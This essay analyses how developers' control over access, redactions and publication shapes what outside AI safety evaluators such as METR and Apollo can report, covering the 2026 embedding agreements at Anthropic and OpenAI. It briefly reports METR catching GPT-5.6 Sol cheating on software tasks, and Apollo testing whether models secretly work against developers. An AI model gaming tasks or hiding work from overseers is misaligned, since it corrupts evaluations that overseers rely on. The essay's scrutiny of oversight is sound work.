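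METR and Redwood's own account is the clearest public evidence that concern about access changes what evaluators write. It applies to tone and emphasis, and nobody has pointed to a finding that they dropped. But tone matters to readers who see only a summary, and METR and Redwood may not know how much they softened it. In experiments by Moore and colleagues, people badly underestimated how much their role had swayed their judgement.

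The findings of the same investigation depended heavily on what the developer handed over. The researchers expected to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. OpenAI supplied a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after the researchers had pointed out gaps. A report written after the first visit could have been honest and still missed part of the incident. Even with six days, the researchers had too much to read, and according to Mother Jones they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

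Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) argue that limits on access, information and time make outside evaluations less rigorous and their conclusions less certain. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access without defining it, so they propose a common way to describe how much access evaluators had. Readers could then distinguish a finding of no problems after four days of prompting the model from the same finding after a month with the training data.

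Finally, the developer can control what evaluators publish. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (November 2025) includes excerpts from the company's contracts with outside evaluators. One required them to get OpenAI's written approval before publishing anything. OpenAI said that it reviewed their work for confidentiality and factual accuracy. The contracts defined confidential information to include whatever an evaluator produced by using an unreleased model. The definition also covered the terms of the contract, so an evaluator bound by it would need OpenAI's permission to tell readers how much control OpenAI had.

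METR (2026) worked under such an arrangement when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post. METR had an informal understanding that they would check only for confidential material, and said it had not changed any conclusion, takeaway or tone as a result. But it warned that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information, so readers should not treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. The post OpenAI approved did include an unfavourable finding, that METR had caught the model cheating on software tasks more often than any public model it had tested with the same set-up.

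METR's redactions can also be trivial. Sato, who works there, listed the material redacted from its 2025 report on GPT-5: details of a checklist of assurances from OpenAI, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report. He said none of it affected METR's conclusions.

A developer's right to block publication makes evaluation results less informative even when the evaluator is honest. Suppose that half of all developers commission an evaluation, that evaluators pass 90% of safe models and 10% of unsafe ones, and that developers block every fail. A published pass keeps its likelihood ratio of 9 in favor of safety, because an honest evaluator wrote it. But readers can't distinguish developers who blocked a fail from those who never commissioned a test. The absence of a report therefore has a likelihood ratio of only 1.7 against safety, compared with 9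 for a published fail. If a model failed, a reader who started at even odds would be 37% confident that it was safe, instead of 10% if the fail had been published. Letting evaluators announce that they had tested a model but could not publish would recover most of the lost information, unless developers also blocked many passes for commercial reasons.

### The terms of autumn 2026

In September, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei wrote that evaluators should be able to release key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later. But two people familiar with the companies' talks with evaluators told Reuters that, as recently as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict control over what embedded evaluators could publish. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed.

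Anthropic told Reuters that this description did not fit all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, criteria, conclusions and choice of what to publish, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators while those evaluators learned how its models work. OpenAI said that it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports, and that its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose any major redactions. Reuters relied on anonymous sources, but Anthropic's answer confirms part of the sources' account.

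The companies feared that evaluators working in their offices would carry trade secrets to rivals. This is a reasonable worry, because the same few organisations evaluate several competing developers. The ideas under discussion included having employees observe the evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. Both measures would have drawbacks for readers. Staff would speak less freely in front of a company observer, and an evaluator confined to one developer could not compare it with others and would depend more on that developer.

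Anthropic announced its first agreement for employee-like access, with METR, in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026). Six METR staff have Anthropic hardware, office space and access to roughly the same internal systems as the company's risk assessors, CNA reported. They do not have access to customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or the company's practices. It can require redactions, and METR can publicly dispute them as long as it does not reveal the redacted text.

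Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic set the permitted categories of redaction in advance and encourages employees to share information with the METR team as they would with a colleague working on the same risks. Anthropic withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work for its competitors, but says it will generally try to share details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it. METR colleagues collaborating with Anthropic on other projects also cannot see the team's work.

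Anthropic compares these evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but admits the comparison is imperfect. The biggest difference is that a bank cannot choose or dismiss its examiners.

METR's agreement is the highest of three tiers that Anthropic is developing. Evaluators in the middle tier receive less information but can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can dispute. Those in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, is in the lowest tier. Anthropic has said that it will consider giving SecureBio more access and publication rights after the review. This gives SecureBio a reason to please Anthropic while Anthropic can block its report, although new evaluators do need time to learn.

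OpenAI's agreements of 16 November are narrower. Apollo Research has a team of six inside the company for four months, testing whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. METR is examining misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, and sets its own priorities within that run. Transluce has six weeks to judge the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests, after which it and OpenAI intend to do about eight weeks of broader work in early 2027. Goodfire is studying the internal workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers, though ITPro notes that it will also publish its findings.

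| Evaluator and developer | What the evaluator sees | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Nearly everything that Anthropic's risk staff see, except customer data, legal advice and model architecture | Its findings, without a veto; Anthropic can make narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Material for reviewing one chapter of a risk report | Only what Anthropic approves |
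| Apollo at OpenAI | Selected models, training data and monitoring records; OpenAI chooses which staff it can interview | Two reports; OpenAI can ask to redact confidential evidence, and employees' statements need OpenAI's confirmation or independent proof |
| METR at OpenAI | Checkpoints, test records and monitoring records from one training run | Under OpenAI's standard practice, findings with confidential material redacted and major redactions disclosed |
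| Transluce at OpenAI | Models, safety documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Models during training runs | Lessons and findings as the work goes on |

Apollo's terms on redaction are fairly strict with OpenAI. OpenAI cannot ask for a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions. The terms on interviews are weaker. Apollo can publish something important it learns from an employee only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. This protects OpenAI from mistaken claims, but also lets it withhold confirmation of a damaging statement that is true. Apollo can then report that OpenAI declined. Readers could treat that as a bad sign, as the receivers in the experiment by Fréchette and colleagues mostly did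 when senders who could not lie kept silent. A refusal will be less useful as a sign if OpenAI often declines for harmless reasons.

### What critics and OpenAI say about the November terms

Critics compare the agreements with the employee-like access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. thezvi points out that the assessors have no access to Slack, where staff discuss their work, and can speak to only some employees. He objects most that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which he considers an evaluator's main job. He still thinks the work is worth doing.

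Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, reports that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the research team. OpenAI can also withhold information from Apollo for reasons of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property. In October METR had said that outsiders studying unreleased models should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that its agreement with METR covers less than METR had proposed.

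OpenAI describes the access as "deep" and says that each evaluator gets what its questions require. It presents the agreements as a first phase, on terms it worked out with input from the assessors, and points out that nobody has yet standardised the norms for embedded assessment. These points address the complaint about access better than the complaint about scope. Six weeks may be enough to judge a set of tests, but a customer who hears that four independent organisations assessed OpenAI may assume that at least one of them examined how the company decides to release a model. Transluce will see information about those decisions only if the follow-on assessment goes ahead.

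As written, Anthropic's terms with METR are clearly better for readers than any of OpenAI's, but they apply to only one evaluator. Anthropic says its other partnerships are at an early stage and have more limited rights. These include its partnership with Accenture, which it had presented as its first embedded evaluator.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Much of what embedded evaluators can learn depends on whether employees will talk to them. In the autumn, OpenAI dismissed Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety or alignment. Korbak had been METR's main technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation. In The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he says OpenAI told him it was firing him for the way he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my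 job," he wrote. He believes the real reason was his months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

Balesni wrote that OpenAI had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he leaked its intellectual property. He denies leaking any. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) quotes OpenAI's reply that all three fired researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". According to thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, OpenAI also said that the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside organisation. A research leader told staff that the dismissals were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out.

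Outsiders cannot settle this dispute, because OpenAI has not said publicly what information the three mishandled. A company is entitled to dismiss people who leak its secrets, and an employee dismissed for leaking would have reason to describe the leak as cooperation with evaluators. But dismissing the people best known for such cooperation, and leaving the reasons vague, would also be a very effective way for a company to discourage it.

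The effect on evaluators may be much the same whichever account is right, because employees who do not know what they may say have a reason to say less. The three asked OpenAI to state clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations, and OpenAI says it strongly agrees with their recommendations. Until employees have such rules and trust them, interviews at OpenAI will probably reveal less than their number suggests, especially since OpenAI chooses whom Apollo can interview.

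### What evaluators asked for

Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), which announced the partnership on 18 September, noted that no standards yet existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. The same day, an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), proposed such standards. More than 100 people had signed it on publication and more than 200 by October. The signatories include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, along with people who work for evaluators, such as the chief executive of Transluce. Evaluators would benefit from better terms, as would the readers of their reports.

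The letter sets five conditions. Evaluators should be independent of the developer and have full editorial control. Developers should embed several organisations with different expertise and let them say where they disagree with each other and with the company's staff. Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings, access and terms. Developers should not be able to retaliate over unflattering findings. Evaluators should have the same access as the senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, including private conversations with staff.

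Of the proposed changes, the rule on redactions would help readers most. It would let developers redact only to protect intellectual property, customers' data, privacy, security and public safety, and would limit how long the redaction process could last, so a developer could not delay a report indefinitely by arguing over the wording. The letter does not ask for the redactions themselves to expire, though that would help readers more. If hidden evidence became public after a year or two, other researchers could do a delayed backcheck of whether the evaluator had judged it fairly, and an evaluator who expected this would have more reason to be careful. OpenAI's 2025 contract excerpts include a clause that ends confidentiality after two years, but it exempts trade secrets, which are what the parties mostly argue about.

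The condition that reports disclose disagreement would also help, because readers now usually see one agreed conclusion. If METR's staff split over a finding, or Anthropic's own researchers thought METR too generous, readers would learn that the evidence was less clear than the conclusion suggested. Evaluators would also get prompt, unfiltered contact with the developer's board, so directors could hear about a problem while lawyers were still arguing over the public version.

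The letter is weakest on protection from retaliation. It mentions lawsuits and loss of funding, but a developer can punish an evaluator more easily by not inviting it back, and can always give another reason for that decision. The letter has no legal force, although it calls for someone to standardise, codify and enforce such conditions. Anthropic's agreement with METR comes close to meeting the letter's condition on access and meets part of its condition on openness. OpenAI's agreements fall short of the conditions on access and on private conversations with staff.

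### Unfavourable findings about Anthropic

METR publicly criticised Anthropic's risk reports at least twice in 2026. In May, METR (2026) judged that the automated research section of Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of model use, and METR thought the survey's small sample, coarse questions and framing made it poor evidence about risk.

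METR criticised Anthropic again on 5 November in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. METR had compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how they differ. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of 2. In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below 2, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but said that the true figure might plausibly be above 2. METR calculated from the private data that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

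These findings rule out the worst suspicion, that METR passes everything, but they are much weaker evidence against subtler bias. In the earlier example, some evaluators report glaring failures but pass every doubtful case. If half of all models are unsafe and a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that an evaluator is of this kind, an unfavourable report lowers that chance only to 10%. If the failure was glaring, the chance stays at 20%, because both kinds of evaluator would have reported it. Doubtful cases are therefore the best evidence about METR's independence. Whether Anthropic had crossed a threshold was such a case, and METR leaned against its host, though only as far as "plausible".

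A better test would be a finding that Anthropic badly wanted to hide. McCandlish, one of its founders, wrote that many of METR's conclusions about the speed of research matched his own. The gap between the two versions of the August report was more awkward for Anthropic, which still let METR publish it. But a developer that can redact any non-public information can choose which embarrassing findings to allow, so readers cannot tell whether there was worse news than what METR published.

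### Evidence that readers cannot see

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that METR could share its main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic had used its redaction rights to withhold most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR described the redacted items in a table where it could, though some were hard to describe without revealing them. It said that readers had to rely on its judgement much more than would be ideal.

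METR's main estimate, a doubling of the earlier pace, relied on judgement about evidence that experts read differently. Its team was not unanimous about the estimate and said that 1.3 or 3 times the earlier pace would not have surprised it. One benchmark analysis gave 1.9 times, but equally reasonable assumptions about task difficulty gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, according to Brinsa. METR worked from records and interviews and did not ask to test the unreleased models. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, although METR found the access better than it had expected.

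ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces McCandlish's defence that the redacted details of what drives the speed-up are commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster. He accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. His argument is stronger here than for most subjects, because evidence that a technique speeds up AI research also shows others how to do it. But the company that gains commercially from the secrecy also decides how much of it safety requires. A government institute could read the hidden evidence and announce whether it agreed with METR, which would give readers a second opinion without revealing the details to competitors.

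Withholding evidence can also change the impression a report gives. KSL reported that METR compared the public and non-public versions of Anthropic's August report, along with other non-public data, and judged that the public version understated the acceleration overall. In this case, a reader who assumed that Anthropic had withheld favourable and unfavourable evidence equally would have been too optimistic.

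Readers can learn from METR's statements about redactions because METR does not give the same reassurance in every report. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions marked in the text. In November, METR reported that most of the best evidence was missing.

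In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity, makes a broader case for publishing evidence. She argues that talk of verifying and auditing is premature because nobody has settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI, and companies do not make claims that outsiders can cleanly confirm or refute. In her view, open evidence would let other researchers develop those methods. METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol supports her point. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model completes half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours if the model's cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR published both figures and called neither a robust measurement. Readers could therefore see how much the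 estimate depended on that one choice, whereas a redacted report would have required them to trust that the evaluator chose well.

McCandlish says the November assessment began well before the embedded arrangement and is separate from it, so it does not test Anthropic's new terms. METR has promised that its embedded team's report will openly describe the limits of the team's scope and access, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. The new terms will matter most if that team finds something Anthropic does not already partly accept.

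### Publishing the best of many attempts

Developers can also withhold entire results instead of passages. The best-documented case is LMArena's leaderboard, where users compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that a few developers could test many private versions of a model there and publish only the score they liked. Meta, for example, tested 27.

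If the 27 variants had been tries at the safety test in the earlier examples, an unsafe model would have had a 94% chance of passing at least once, so a published pass would have been almost no evidence of safety. The leaderboard differs because its votes measure users' preferences, and variants can differ in real quality, but the best score in a large group is always partly luck. Several of the study's researchers worked for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. LMArena replied that it keeps collecting votes after a model's release, which should gradually reduce the effect of a lucky start.

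LMArena tightened its rules in April 2025, after the version of Llama 4 near the top of its leaderboard turned out not to be the one Meta had released. But some of the developers it ranks are now paying customers, and they would not want LMArena to publish their discarded scores. Publishing only the number of private variants behind each score would be less contentious, and would let readers discount the score accordingly.

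In its November announcement, OpenAI named four assessors and their questions before the work began, so readers can notice if a report never appears. The announcement's critics overlook this advantage. Apollo has promised two reports covering four specific claims, so readers would notice a missing claim as easily as a failed one.
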